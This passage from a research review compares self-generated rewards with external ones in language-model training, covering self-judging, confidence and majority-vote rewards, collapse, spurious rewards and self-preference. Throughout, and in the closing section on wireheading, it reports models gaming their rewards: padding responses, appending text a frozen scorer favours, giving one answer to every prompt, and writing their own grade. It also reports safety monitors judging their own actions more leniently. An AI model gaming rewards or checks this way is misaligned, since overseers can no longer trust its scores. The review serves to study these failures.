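1. For the first model, they fine-tuned Llama 2 on 3,200 human-written responses and 1,630 examples of grading that agreed with human rankings. A model trained only on the responses had written the grades.
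2. For the second, a fixed chat model wrote new prompts, and the first model answered them and graded its own answers. This produced 3,964 pairs of better and worse responses for a round of DPO.
3. For the third, the second model answered and graded in the same way, which produced 6,942 pairs for another round.

The paper counts three iterations, but the first is ordinary supervised training, so only two rounds used self-generated rewards.

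In the main evaluation, GPT-4 compared each model's responses with those of GPT-4 Turbo on the 805 instructions in AlpacaEval 2.0. It chose the first model's responses 9.94% of the time, the second's 15.38% and the third's 20.44%. The researchers also compared responses to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and the later models again did better.

The model's judging also improved, though a judge that changes during training could have become worse. The researchers measured how often the model's scores put two responses in the same order as human rankings did. The figure was 65.1% for a model that had seen no grading examples, and 78.7%, 80.4% and 81.7% for the three successive models. The human-ranked examples therefore account for 13.6 points of improvement and the two self-scored rounds for 3, even though the self-scored rounds contained no new grading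 examples. The researchers suggest that the model became a better judge because it became better at following instructions in general.

The main experiments include no run trained on an external reward. They compare each model with its predecessors, so the doubled win rate shows that training on self-generated rewards was better than stopping after the first model. The experiments don't measure how much the same starting model would have improved with a separate reward model.

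The researchers also used an external judge to help decide when to stop training. They saved a copy of the model every 200 steps and had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare its responses with those of the previous copy. A self-generated reward may help at first and do damage later. If so, having an external judge pick the stopping point removes much of the risk.

The result is also harder to interpret because the average response more than doubled in length between the first and third models, and Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that longer responses tend to get higher ratings. Win rates rose in most categories but not in mathematics or logical reasoning, and accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7%. The researchers conclude that the training mainly helped the model use knowledge it already had.

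### Adding a separate reward model

Zhou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Consistency of the Internal Reward Models Improves Self-Rewarding Language Models*, ran the missing comparison on a much smaller model, Mistral-7B. They taught it to answer and to grade, then put it through three rounds of DPO with 4,000 prompts per round and four responses per prompt. The runs differed in how they decided which response was better:

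- *Written self-judge.* The current model grades each response, as in Yuan and colleagues' procedure.
- *Implicit self-reward.* A model trained with DPO can double as a reward model. Its score for a response is $\beta \log\bigl(\pi_\theta(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\bigr)$, which measures how much more probable the current model makes the response than a reference copy does.
- *Separate reward model.* An external network, Skywork-Reward-8B, picks the better response.
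- *Combined self-rewards.* This is Zhou and colleagues' own method. It trains the written judgement and the implicit reward to agree, and uses a pair for DPO only if they do.

A version of GPT-4 Turbo then judged the final models on AlpacaEval 2.0. The length-controlled win rate in the table adjusts for the judge's tendency to favour long responses.

| Source of the preferences | Length-controlled win rate, before and after | Raw win rate, before and after |
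|---|---|---|
| Written self-judge | 10.65 → 10.74 | 6.35 → 7.22 |
| Implicit self-reward | 10.66 → 14.15 | 6.35 → 11.43 |
| Separate reward model | 10.18 → 15.91 | 5.89 → 10.68 |
| Combined self-rewards | 10.81 → 24.92 | 5.96 → 23.85 |

The written self-judge raised the length-controlled rate to 12.58 in its first round, but the next two rounds reversed nearly all of that gain. The separate reward model finished five points higher. The two rewards were therefore clearly not equivalent here in performance after a fixed amount of training.

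Self-judging probably failed on Mistral-7B because the model was a very poor judge. Zhou and colleagues tested it on RewardBench, a collection of response pairs in which one is known to be better, and its written judgements were right only about half the time. By the formula for the two-answer case, a judge no better than chance gives no average push in either direction. Yuan and colleagues' judge, which was ten times the size, agreed with human rankings in nearly four cases out of five, though the two tests differ, so the figures are only roughly comparable. This failure is therefore weak evidence against self-judging by more capable models.

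The instruction-tuned version of Mistral-7B judged somewhat better, at about 60%, and its raw win rate rose from 16.14% to 28.44%. But its length-controlled win rate barely changed overall, starting at 23.52%, peaking at 26.74% after one round and falling back to 24.01%. The average response nearly doubled in length, which accounts for most of the apparent progress. Yuan and colleagues reported only raw win rates, so some of their gain may also have come from longer responses.

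The implicit self-reward came much closer to the separate reward model, with a lower length-controlled rate and a slightly higher raw one. The starting models' length-controlled rates already varied by more than half a point before this training, so I would not conclude much from which of these two scored higher.

The combined method beat the separate reward model by nine points, but it had several advantages that the other run lacked and that were unrelated to where the scores came from. It relabelled pairs at every training step instead of once per round, discarded pairs on which its two judgements disagreed, averaged over four judging prompts and penalised length. Two external reward models with the same filter might have gained just as much, so the nine-point gain is due to a better training procedure at least as much as to a better source of reward.

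### A larger judge, with the method held fixed

Chen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *ACE-RL*, come closer to changing only the judge. They used GRPO to train Qwen3-4B to write long texts, in two pairs of runs. In each pair, the judge was Qwen3-4B itself in one run and the larger Qwen3-8B in the other. In the first pair, the judge gave each text a general quality score. In the second, it marked each item on a checklist for the task as fully, partly or not met. The average mark supplied half the reward, and closeness to a target length supplied the other half. A separate critic model, fine-tuned for the purpose, scored the results on WritingBench, a set of 1,000 writing tasks.

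| Reward | Qwen3-4B as judge | Qwen3-8B as judge |
|---|---|---|
| General quality score | 78.16 | 79.65 |
| Checklist and length | 81.76 | 82.56 |

The untrained model scored 72.43. When the 4B model judged its own work with the checklist, it improved 92% as much as it did with the larger judge. With the general quality score, it improved 79% as much. Switching from the general score to the checklist added about three points or more with either judge, at least twice the gain from switching to the larger judge.

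The 4B model's only contribution to this reward was deciding whether a text met each checklist item. A far larger model, Qwen3-235B, wrote the checklists and set the target lengths, and measuring length requires no judgement. The paper calls this a self-reward setting. If the judge kept its starting weights while the policy trained, as a separately deployed reward model normally would, it was a frozen self-judge, and the result does not show what happens when the judge changes too.

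A gap of 0.8 points between two judges is also hard to interpret, because a better judge does not always train a better policy. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained one model on science questions several times, changing only the judge, and had GPT-4o evaluate the results. Their main judges were Qwen3 models of four sizes, each with a small classifier fitted to GPT-4o's labels, so all of them carried outside information. Each larger judge agreed more with GPT-4o on a fixed set of responses, but the trained policy scored 0.562 with the smallest judge, 0.643 with the next, 0.588 with the third and 0.506 with the largest. The researchers suggest that the larger judges scored so many outputs near the maximum that GRPO had little difference left to learn from. The gap between the judges in *ACE-RL* could likewise come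 mostly from how they spread their scores, rather than from one of them being the policy.

### Getting more out of the same judge

A self-judge can be more useful on some tasks than on others, even when its weights stay the same. *Reinforcement Learning with Comparative Evidence for Social Intelligence* (Ong, Ryan and colleagues, 2026) trained Qwen3.5-9B on four tasks: explaining people's intentions in videos, recognising sentiment, recognising humour, and respecting users' stated preferences. One baseline uses a frozen self-judge that scores answers directly. Averaged over three runs, this baseline gained 2.0 to 2.5 points on three of the tasks and lost 2.7 on humour. The scores for sentiment and humour came from benchmark labels, and a language model marked the other two tasks.

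In the researchers' own method, the same frozen copy takes each pair of different answers and writes claims that, if true, would favour one over the other. For example, if one answer is that "Nice job" was praise and the other is that it was sarcasm, a claim might be that the speaker's tone contradicts the words. The copy then checks each claim against the video or text. An answer's score is the fraction of claims for it that the copy finds true, minus the fraction against it that the copy finds true. The score does not depend on how often the policy gave an answer. The top-scoring answer earns a reward of 1 and the others earn 0.

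Training on these rewards raised scores by 3.2 points on intentions, 6.1 on sentiment, 6.4 on humour and 30.7 on preferences. On humour, rewards from the same frozen weights lowered the score under one way of asking and raised it under another. The new procedure also corrected about half of the direct judge's mistakes on sentiment and 43% of those on humour. On sentiment, verdicts based on a single claim were right only 54% of the time, compared with 69% for verdicts based on twelve claims.

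These results support the idea that a model can have knowledge that doesn't show in its direct answers or even its direct judgements. They also make it harder to give a single verdict on self-judges, because changing only the judging prompt may change how they compare with an external reward. Ong and colleagues mainly compare rewards built without training labels, so their comparison does not measure how much more the model would have improved with the true labels. The large gain on preferences may be partly due to an easy task, since the earlier conversation often contains explicit evidence.

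Their procedure also writes new claims as the policy's answers change. In a single run on the preference task, training with regenerated claims reached 77.8%. Training with claims written once at the start reached 46.6%, barely above the untrained model's 44.7%. The judge's weights were frozen in both cases, so the low score came from applying old claims to new answers.

Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, saw a similar problem in story writing. When they trained Qwen3-4B on absolute scores from a fixed rubric, the reward rose almost to its maximum, but GPT-5.2's comparisons with the untrained model's stories showed no consistent improvement. The fixed rubric thus produced the same pattern that a self-generated reward produces when training collapses.

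Their remedy keeps a frozen copy of the starting model as judge but asks it to compare two stories at a time on a single criterion. A story's reward is the fraction of the other stories in its group that it beats:

$$R(x,y_i) = \frac{1}{G-1}\sum_{j\neq i} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \text{ beats } y_j\,],$$

where $G$ is the size of the group. If every comparison has one winner, these rewards always average one half. Absolute scores can drift up until every story gets full marks and the differences disappear, but a story can only raise its win rate at the expense of others. Every 100 steps the procedure adds a new criterion and gives it half the total weight, so that a trick that works on the old criteria becomes less profitable.

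Training on this reward continued to help beyond 1,000 steps, whereas training on the fixed rubric stopped helping within a few hundred. Human readers preferred the resulting model's stories to the untrained model's 70.5% of the time. In GPT-5.2's comparisons the figure was 73.9%, against 57.5% for the model trained on the fixed rubric. Human readers took no part in training, so their preference is stronger evidence of real improvement than a rise in the judge's own scores. However, the list of criteria is supplied to the procedure, so the standard does not come only from the judge.

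A policy can exploit a judge without having learned anything new. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* describes a 2026 study by Zhou (not the Mistral-7B study) in which training against a language-model judge that had no reference answers inflated the scores. Sampling several outputs from the model before this training and keeping the one that the judge scored highest inflated them in the same way. The model was already producing the errors that the judge scored too highly, and training made them more common.

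### A judge that matches the answer key

Mathematics allows a stricter comparison because an answer key can provide one of the rewards and also score the final evaluation. In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) trained Qwen3-1.7B on competition problems for 100 steps of a GRPO variant, with the same prompts and settings in every run. They included a run with random rewards because Qwen models can improve at mathematics even when the reward is meaningless. The table gives accuracy on MATH500, 500 problems held out from training.

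| Reward during training | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 72.2 |
| Random | 72.8 |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 |
| Calibrated judge | 76.8 |
| Answer key | 76.9 |

Both judges estimate the probability that an answer is correct without seeing the reference answer. The ordinary judge takes this estimate from the probabilities a language model gives to the words for its options. The calibrated judge adds a trained component that the authors' company built. "Calibrated" means that about 80% of the answers scored at 0.8 should be correct. The researchers adjusted both judges on 1,024 labelled answers from other models, then froze them.

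The paper describes the ordinary judge as having the same backbone, meaning the same 27-billion-parameter model as the calibrated judge, not the same model as the policy. Neither judge shares weights with the policy, Qwen3-1.7B, so both provide external rewards, and the near-tie with the answer key is a result about external judges. A run in which Qwen3-1.7B judged its own answers would be informative about self-generated rewards. A model sixteen times the size of the policy can recognise many mistakes that the policy would repeat when checking itself.

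The tie between the calibrated judge and the answer key is uncertain. The 95% interval for the difference runs from -1.75 to +1.5 points. Each reward had only one training run, and evaluating one saved model twice gave 74.85% and 73.90%. The calibrated judge's advantage over the ordinary one is also within the noise. In addition, 57% of the groups of eight outputs were either all correct or all wrong, so an answer key had no differences to reward in those groups and a good judge had almost none. This gave the two rewards less opportunity to produce different models.

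Agnihotri and Kapoor also measured solution length. The average rose from 837 tokens to about 1,050 in both the run that used the calibrated judge and the run that used the answer key. The run that used the ordinary judge gained more than three points of accuracy with hardly any change in length.

The near-tie disappeared on harder problems. When the researchers trained only on the 1,758 problems that the model mostly failed, the model reached 74.1% accuracy after 50 training steps with a reward from the calibrated judge, which included partial credit for sound early steps, and 75.3% with the answer key. That difference is not statistically significant, but accuracy on the training problems was also lower with the judge. The judge had become overconfident, with an average estimate of 0.28 when only 17% of the answers were right. Correct answers earned an average reward of 0.73 and wrong ones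 0.41. By the two-answer calculation, that difference of 0.32 gives about a third of the push that an answer key gives. Training accuracy was still rising at the end, so the judge may have slowed learning without changing the accuracy the model would eventually reach.

### Does a model favour its own writing?

*Self-preference* is a judge's tendency to score its own text above text of equal quality from others. It is hard to measure because the judge's text and the others' may differ in quality. Suppose a judge accepts 95% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, whoever wrote them. If its own answers are right 85% of the time and another model's 60% of the time, it will accept about 87% of its own and 73% of the other's. This difference comes entirely from the judge's answers being right more often, but it could be mistaken for self-preference.

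If there is an answer key, a researcher can separate the two by comparing acceptance rates among correct answers and then among wrong ones. Otherwise, they can keep the text the same and vary the clues about who wrote it.

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* surveys recent studies of this kind, which disagree. Mahbub and Feng (2025) found that self-preference dropped when they altered outputs to disguise their authorship, but recovered when they removed more of the differences in style. Khullar and colleagues (2026) found that models monitoring actions for safety were more lenient when the layout of the conversation implied that an action was their own, although a plain statement of authorship did not have this effect by itself. Guey and Bougault (2026) detected no self-preference when models judged revisions of their own drafts that a verifier had already validated.

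*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* reports an experiment that kept code fixed and changed only an explicit claim about who had written it. The judges were no more protective of code described as their own, and the only effect that survived correction for multiple tests was that they were harsher on code they had actually written. The experiment covers two frontier models and one set of Python tasks, and a further test that tried to isolate the effect of common authorship was inconclusive. Overall, the evidence for self-preference seems stronger where quality is a matter of opinion or the clues to authorship are implicit, and weaker where something outside the judge has checked the work, but there are too few studies to settle the question.

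A judge with no self-preference may still be bad at finding its own mistakes. The same two frontier models were only weakly able to recognise faulty programs that they had written and that passed the tests. This can happen without leniency, because a model that misunderstands a task when writing a program may misunderstand it again when checking.

The distinction matters for training because the policy writes all the outputs in a group, so a bonus affects the update only if it is larger for some outputs than for others. A frozen self-judge might give higher scores to outputs that still resemble its own style, which would keep the policy near its starting point. The style a live judge favours would change with the policy. Errors that the judge shares with the policy do not cancel out as an equal bonus does, because they raise the scores of particular wrong answers relative to right ones. Shared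 errors are therefore probably the larger concern when comparing self-generated rewards with external ones.

### Self-judges in released models

Developers have nonetheless used self-judgement to train models they release. According to Agnihotri and Kapoor, DeepSeek-V4's developers replaced separate reward models that output a single number with the policy itself, which writes assessments guided by a rubric. Kimi K2's training included a reward for which the model critiques its own outputs, comparing them in pairs against rubrics. For its successor, Kimi K3, the judge writes a rubric and then ranks the candidates in a tournament of pairwise comparisons.

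The amount of outside information in such a reward depends largely on who writes the rubric. In *ACE-RL*, a much larger model wrote the checklists, so a small model judging its own answers only had to apply them. If a judge writes its own rubric and misunderstands what a good answer requires, the rubric will contain the same misunderstanding. Agnihotri and Kapoor add that none of the three developers reports whether the judge's scores are calibrated, and that the Kimi K2 report leaves better handling of uncertainty to future work.

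## Training runs that reward agreement or confidence

Agreement and confidence rewards allow cleaner experiments than written judgements do, because a researcher can replace an answer key with them and change nothing else. In most of these comparisons, the self-rewarded model and the model trained with the answer key improve together at first, sometimes with the self-rewarded model ahead, and then the self-rewarded model gets worse. Researchers disagree about what causes the early gains and whether the decline is avoidable.

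### Confidence and votes against an answer key

Zhao and colleagues used GRPO to train two small pretrained models, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B, on the 7,500 competition mathematics problems in the MATH training set. For each model, one run rewarded answers that matched the answer key and another, with identical settings, rewarded self-certainty. A third run, for the larger model only, rewarded the most common answer. The table gives the larger model's accuracy, in percent, on two sets of mathematics problems and two sets of programming problems. The training included no programming problems.

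| Reward during training | GSM8K | MATH500 | LiveCodeBench | CRUXEval-O |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 67.3 | 54.4 | 9.3 | 23.6 |
| Answer key | 82.6 | 63.6 | 8.5 | 34.1 |
| Agreement | 82.0 | 63.6 | 8.6 | 29.9 |
| Confidence | 79.2 | 61.2 | 15.3 | 41.6 |

In mathematics, the training subject, the model trained on agreement scored as well as the one trained with the answer key, and the model trained on confidence scored two to three points lower. Despite these similar scores, the runs produced different models. In programming, the confidence-trained model scored about seven points higher than the answer-key model on both tests. The researchers suggest that this is because it tends to reason in prose before it writes code.

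Zhao and colleagues also report that the confidence reward works faster. After only ten updates, the 3B model scored 81.1% on GSM8K and 61.8% on MATH500 with the confidence reward, against 75.8% and 59.6% with the answer key. By the end of training, the answer-key run had gained another 6.8 and 4.0 points, while the confidence run had lost 1.9 and 0.6. All of the confidence run's measured gain in mathematics therefore came in the first ten updates. The 1.5B model kept improving under both rewards, but before training it scored only 0.2% on GSM8K and answered chat-style prompts with repetitive nonsense.

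### What the early gain consists of

In *No Free Lunch*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used nearly the same set-up, including the same training problems, number of problems per update and KL weight. They tried three confidence rewards on Qwen2.5-3B, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-4B. At first these matched or beat training with an answer key. After about 20 updates accuracy began to fall, and it eventually dropped below its level before training. Some runs broke down suddenly, with enormous gradients and shorter responses. But Qwen2.5-Math, which had already trained on large amounts of mathematics, kept improving.

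To find out what Qwen2.5-3B had learned in the good phase, the researchers sorted its MATH500 responses by whether the answer was right and whether it was in the requested format.

| Updates | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 | 205 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 | 206 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 | 235 |

(The paper's text gives 235 as the final number of right answers, but that is the number of wrong ones.) A grader that credits only correctly formatted answers would show a gain of 28 in the first 20 updates, even though the number of right answers did not rise. The model had learned to format its answers correctly, and it then got worse at mathematics.

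This would also explain why Zhang and colleagues found little or no gain in instruction-tuned models, which usually follow formatting requests already. The researchers instead point to entropy, a measure of how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. Base models start with high entropy, so training has more uncertainty to reduce. To test this, they averaged the weights of a base model and its instruction-tuned version in different proportions and trained each mixture on self-certainty. Mixtures with up to 15% of the instruction-tuned weights improved a good deal, while the mixture with 20%, which had lower entropy, hardly improved. But adding instruction-tuned weights presumably improves formatting as well, so the result fits both explanations.

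Zhang and colleagues link the later decline to a drop in words such as "but", "wait" and "because", which tend to appear where a model reconsiders or justifies a step. The frequency of these words in Qwen3-1.7B's responses fell from 0.054 to 0.034 over 80 updates. On this account, training first reduces needless hesitation and then reduces the model's checking of its work. The counts are consistent with this explanation, but they don't show that the drop in these words caused the errors.

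### Voting until every answer is the same

Agreement rewards usually last longer than confidence rewards. The survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) cites work by Shafayat and colleagues (2025) in which majority-vote training improved a model and then collapsed as the model learned to exploit its own votes. The outcome in those runs depended on the training problems. On MATH-12K, a fairly easy set, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved about as much with majority votes as with an answer key. On DAPO, a harder set of about 17,000 problems, its accuracy with majority votes rose and then collapsed, while its accuracy with an answer key kept improving. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, was also stable on MATH-12K and collapsed on DAPO.

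After 1,200 updates on DAPO, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave 1 as its final answer to every prompt, surrounded by incoherent text. These responses earn the maximum agreement reward because every sample matches the majority answer. With an answer key, they would be rewarded only on problems whose answer is 1.

He et al. studied the collapse in more detail with Qwen3-1.7B-Base on the same DAPO problems. They tested the model on three mathematics competitions, averaging over 32 solutions to each problem. Early in training, the run rewarded by majority vote matched or exceeded the run rewarded by the answer key on all three. Later, its agreement reward kept rising while its test scores and the accuracy of its majority votes fell.

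The researchers then tried to prevent the problem by varying the sampling temperature (how randomly the model picks tokens), the number of outputs per weight update, the KL penalty and the number of samples per prompt. Some of these choices mattered a lot, but performance eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most stabilising choices, training still collapsed after around 1,000 updates, or roughly four passes through the problems.

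He and colleagues conclude that collapse is inevitable, but their tuning experiments support this only for one model on one dataset, and some of their other runs did not collapse. In a comparison of four models, the votes of Qwen2.5-1.5B were almost never right by update 200. The rewards of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, a model of the same size further trained on worked reasoning, stayed more than 80% accurate throughout. Llama-3.1-8B failed by update 40, and a version with further supervised training failed later. The base models began with higher entropy than their fine-tuned counterparts but collapsed sooner, so He and colleagues doubt that entropy explains when self-rewarded training works.

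He et al. define the *collapse step* as the update at which the accuracy of the vote-based reward drops below 1%. They measured it for seven models from three families, using settings that hasten collapse, and it ranged from 14 to 195. The models that collapsed later also gained more from ordinary training with an answer key. The likely reason is that both kinds of training amplify correct answers the model already produces, so a model that produces more of them benefits more from either. However, seven models is a small sample, and models from the same family are not independent tests.

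### Different rewards fail differently

In theory nearly all these rewards sharpen the model towards what it already favoured. In practice, He and colleagues found that five of them failed in three ways:

- *Slow decline.* Self-certainty and majority voting lost accuracy gradually and had not collapsed after one pass through the data.
- *Shrinking responses.* The total probability of a response is a product over its tokens, so it favours brevity. At 95% per token, a response of 20 tokens has a probability of 36%, and one of 200 tokens has a probability of about 0.004%. The model became confident and far too brief.
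- *Repetition.* Two rewards average certainty over the tokens, which removes the penalty on length but makes padding profitable. If a response of 100 tokens has a mean log-probability of −0.20, adding 100 repeated tokens at 99% each improves the mean to about −0.11.

An answer key does not reward padding or brevity in themselves. Both faults come from particular reward formulas, and He and colleagues expect averaging over length to mostly fix the shrinking. But repetition can raise an averaged reward, so this fix could introduce padding. The slow decline is harder to attribute to a formula because voting does not depend on individual tokens.

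### Training on a few problems

Averages over thousands of problems can hide whether a self-generated reward ever corrects a mistake. He et al. therefore trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 MATH500 problems, one at a time, for 100 passes each, with mean log-probability as the reward. In 22 cases, the model became more certain of its initial answer, whether right or wrong. Its answer changed from wrong to right in two cases and from right to wrong in one. The two corrections were on problems where the highest-scoring sample was usually right even though the model's most likely response was wrong.

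Sharpening on one problem can still help on another. The researchers picked six problems on which the highest-scoring sample was mostly wrong and trained a separate copy of the model on each. On two problems outside the training set, the model's answers went from wrong to right. These were the same two that had improved in this way when the model trained on them directly, so they were probably easy to correct. The experiment doesn't show how often such transfer happens.

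Whether training collapses also depends on the number of problems. He et al. trained the same model with majority votes as the reward on sets of 32 to 16,384 DAPO problems, always for 600 updates of 32 problems each. Training was stable with up to 128 problems and collapsed with 512 or more. They repeated the runs at 32, 128 and 512 problems with three random seeds and got the same result.

All the runs made the same number of updates, so longer exposure to the reward cannot explain the difference. The model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest run and about once in the largest. Once the model's samples all agree on 32 problems, it stops learning from them, because equal rewards produce no update. With thousands of problems, the samples nearly always still disagree on at least one. He and colleagues found that the model trained on 512 problems drifted about twice as far from its starting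 point as the one trained on 32. They describe learning on small sets as local overfitting that does not change the model's general behaviour. Ding's account predicts a similar threshold, because a shared bias has less time to grow when there are fewer problems.

Agreement rewards are therefore well suited to *test-time training*, in which a developer trains the model on the particular questions they want answered, without supplying the answers. When He and colleagues did this with the 40 problems of AMC 2023, accuracy rose and then levelled off, both on those problems and on AIME 2024. The model ends up assigning nearly all its probability to one answer for each question, which does little harm if nobody intends to train it further.

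In a harsher test, the researchers selected 32 problems on which the starting model's majority answer was nearly always wrong. After 100 updates, none of the votes matched the answer key. The model still did not collapse, and its scores on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 rose. Wrong votes cannot have taught the model correct answers, so at least part of the benefit of voting must come from something other than their accuracy.

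### Gains from rewards that carry no information

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B improves even when its rewards are random or favour wrong answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of scoring errors in this kind of training, reports that random rewards raised the model's MATH500 score by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points for correct rewards. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse. The gains mostly disappeared on AIME 2025, a newer competition.

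*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) replicated these runs with random rewards and with rewards for matching a wrong majority answer. Both rewards clearly raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's accuracy, but they barely improved its instruction-tuned version and eventually harmed Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

A random reward should, on average, push the model in neither direction under the two-answer formula, so something else in the training must have raised the scores. Researchers have proposed several explanations.

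One is the limit that GRPO puts on changes in a token's probability. When the algorithm makes several updates on the same batch, it typically stops pushing a token up once its probability has grown by 20%, and stops pushing it down once it has shrunk by 20%. A token that starts at 90% can't grow by 20% without passing 100%, so the limit only ever blocks downward pushes on it. For a token that starts at 1%, the limit applies in both directions. Random pushes therefore no longer cancel out, and tokens that were already likely become more likely on average. Shao and colleagues argue that in Qwen2.5-Math this amplifies a tendency to reason in the style of computer code, which works well for that model. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) also finds that random rewards with this limit mainly change the model's entropy, and compares the effect to training that minimises entropy directly. If so,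 a random reward is in effect a weak confidence reward. But *Checking the Checkers* also cites researchers who calculate that the bias is too small to carry a learning signal, and who find gains from random rewards in strong models outside the Qwen family.

Another possible explanation is contamination, meaning the test questions were in the model's original training data. If so, any training that nudges the model into recalling memorised solutions would raise its score. *Checking the Checkers* reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, given the first 60% of each MATH500 problem, can reproduce the rest for 54.6% of them, compared with 3.8% for Llama-3.1-8B. On a benchmark free of such leaks, only correct rewards gave stable gains. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) traces the gains to particular layers that, it argues, switch the model from reasoning to recall. But its evidence is not fully independent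 of the gains it is meant to explain, because the paper treats a question as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. The model may simply have learned to solve some of those questions.

Formatting probably contributes too. *Reasoning or Memorization?* reports that the Qwen base models score much worse when questions are in the official chat format. A base model tested in an awkward format starts with an artificially low score, and training can recover the lost points without teaching it any mathematics.

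The mechanism, whatever it is, depends on the model being trained as well as the text it learns from. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) trained two checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B, one from pretraining and one from a later stage, on identical responses with identical random rewards. The outcomes differed, and chance in which responses earned a reward cannot explain the difference because both checkpoints received the same rewards.

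These results show that any comparison between a self-generated reward and an answer key also needs a run with random rewards. Suppose a researcher trains Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a new self-generated reward and MATH500 accuracy rises by 22 points. Random rewards raise it by 21.4 points, so the new reward adds almost nothing beyond them. Without that run, the researcher would have only the answer key's 29-point gain for comparison, and might conclude that the new reward provides three quarters of the benefit without any labels.

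The random-reward control has to come from the same experiment, because its result varies widely between experiments. Random rewards added 21.4 points in Shao and colleagues' set-up and 0.6 in Agnihotri and Kapoor's. Zhao and colleagues report that random rewards caused a catastrophic collapse in theirs, so their confidence reward did beat an uninformative one. He and colleagues' main comparison is only between voting and the answer key. Wrong votes on 32 problems also raised their model's scores, so the early match between the two rewards may be partly due to gains that many rewards would have produced. The parity on MATH-12K is open to the same doubt, because it involves the model that benefits from random rewards, but it extended to AIME 2025, where random rewards barely helped.

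### Do the remedies remove the collapse?

The simplest remedy is to stop training before accuracy collapses. In the DAPO runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, accuracy peaked at nearly the same update on every test set, so a small labelled sample is enough to find the peak. Holding out 1% of the problems, about 170, worked well. Early stopping doesn't fix the cause of the collapse, and it limits the gain to what the model achieves before then. It also requires correct answers for the held-out problems.

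Another approach is to collect the votes once, from the starting model, and train on those fixed answers. On DAPO this made training much more stable and gave about the same accuracy as live voting. The model can no longer raise its reward by answering 1 to everything, because the recorded answers differ from problem to problem. It also can't learn from votes that have improved, so the recorded majority, including its mistakes, is an upper limit on what it can learn. Fixed votes can still wreck a model, as He and colleagues showed with 1,024 updates on a single batch of votes.

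Freezing a confidence scorer had the opposite effect. When Zhao and colleagues computed self-certainty with a frozen copy of the starting model, the policy learned by about the hundredth update to append an extra, already solved problem to its answers, which the frozen copy scored highly. Responses grew much longer and accuracy collapsed, while a run with a live scorer stayed stable. Freezing the scorer probably worked differently from freezing the answers because a policy can match a recorded answer only by giving that answer, whereas a frozen scorer assigns a number to any text, and training can find high-scoring text that doesn't improve the answer. A live scorer doesn't guarantee stability either, as the decline in Zhang and colleagues' runs shows.

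Several newer methods aim to make the vote more reliable. Co-Rewarding, described in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision*, also asks the model related versions of each question, rewards agreement between the answers, and takes the votes from a teacher copy that updates slowly. This should filter out errors that depend on the wording. It would not catch a dropped carry that occurs under every phrasing, and a model that answers 1 to every question would still be rewarded because its answers always agree. The slow teacher delays that outcome but does not rule it out. TTRL-Guard detects when correct answers are disappearing from the vote and intervenes before a wrong majority becomes entrenched. According to the survey, such safeguards reduce the model's tendency to confirm its own errors, but the reward still depends on the model's own answers.

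*RESTRAIN* uses all of the model's sampled answers instead of only the most common one. It penalises overconfident responses and gives less credit on problems where the samples disagree. It reports gains of up to 140.7% on a competition benchmark, which must be relative to an earlier score, since accuracy cannot rise by more than 100 points. Giving less credit for split votes should help most where the model is undecided and least where it is consistently wrong. The second case may be common, since *Beyond Majority Voting*, by Wu, Tan and colleagues, reports that correct solutions to complex problems are often in the minority. It proposes having the model reflect on its solutions instead of taking a simple vote.

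When researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on only the easiest third of DAPO, the model did not collapse in three passes, and it reached about the same accuracy as when it was trained on the whole set with an answer key. They could identify the easy problems without labels by choosing those on which the model's samples agreed most often. Ding's theory would suggest this result, since the model's answers are hard to flip on problems where it is already confident. The agreement reward quickly settled at around 0.9, leaving little to learn from, and the researchers allow that longer training might still end in collapse.

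All of these remedies still reward agreement, and the published runs show at most that collapse did not occur within the training budget. In their self-verification runs, He and colleagues replaced the vote with the model's own check of its Countdown expressions. Trained on 4,000 puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B-Base and Qwen3-4B-Base both ended with higher accuracy than under a confidence reward. Around update 200, the accuracy of the verdicts dropped as training led the model to produce expressions that it wrongly accepted. Verdict accuracy then recovered and settled somewhat above one half, while the true success rate kept rising. An instruction-tuned version of the smaller model started above 60% and finished above 80%.

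The judge's weights changed throughout these runs, so a score that changes with the policy does not by itself cause collapse. Giving the same answer to every puzzle would win every vote, but it would fail the model's own check as long as the model still did the arithmetic when checking. However, Countdown is about the most favourable case for self-checking. He and colleagues did not try this procedure on competition problems, where a model that cannot solve a problem often cannot tell whether a solution is right.

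## Experiments that let the model set its own grade

On Countdown, the policy could raise its self-assigned reward only by writing expressions that its own check accepted. Africa and Ting removed that restriction by rewarding the model with whatever grade it wrote after its answer.

### Wireheading and the dominance lemma

*Wireheading* means raising a reward by interfering with its measurement instead of doing the task the reward was meant to encourage. The name goes back to 1950s experiments in which rats with electrodes in their brains stimulated themselves compulsively and neglected natural rewards such as food. Africa and Ting treat wireheading as a special case of *reward hacking*, which covers the exploitation of any flaw in a reward. A model that pads its essays because a reward model prefers long ones is hacking the reward, but the reward model still works as its developers built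 it. A model that writes its own grade of 1 controls the measurement. A better reward formula might stop the padding, but the only way to fix the self-written grade is to remove the model's control over it.

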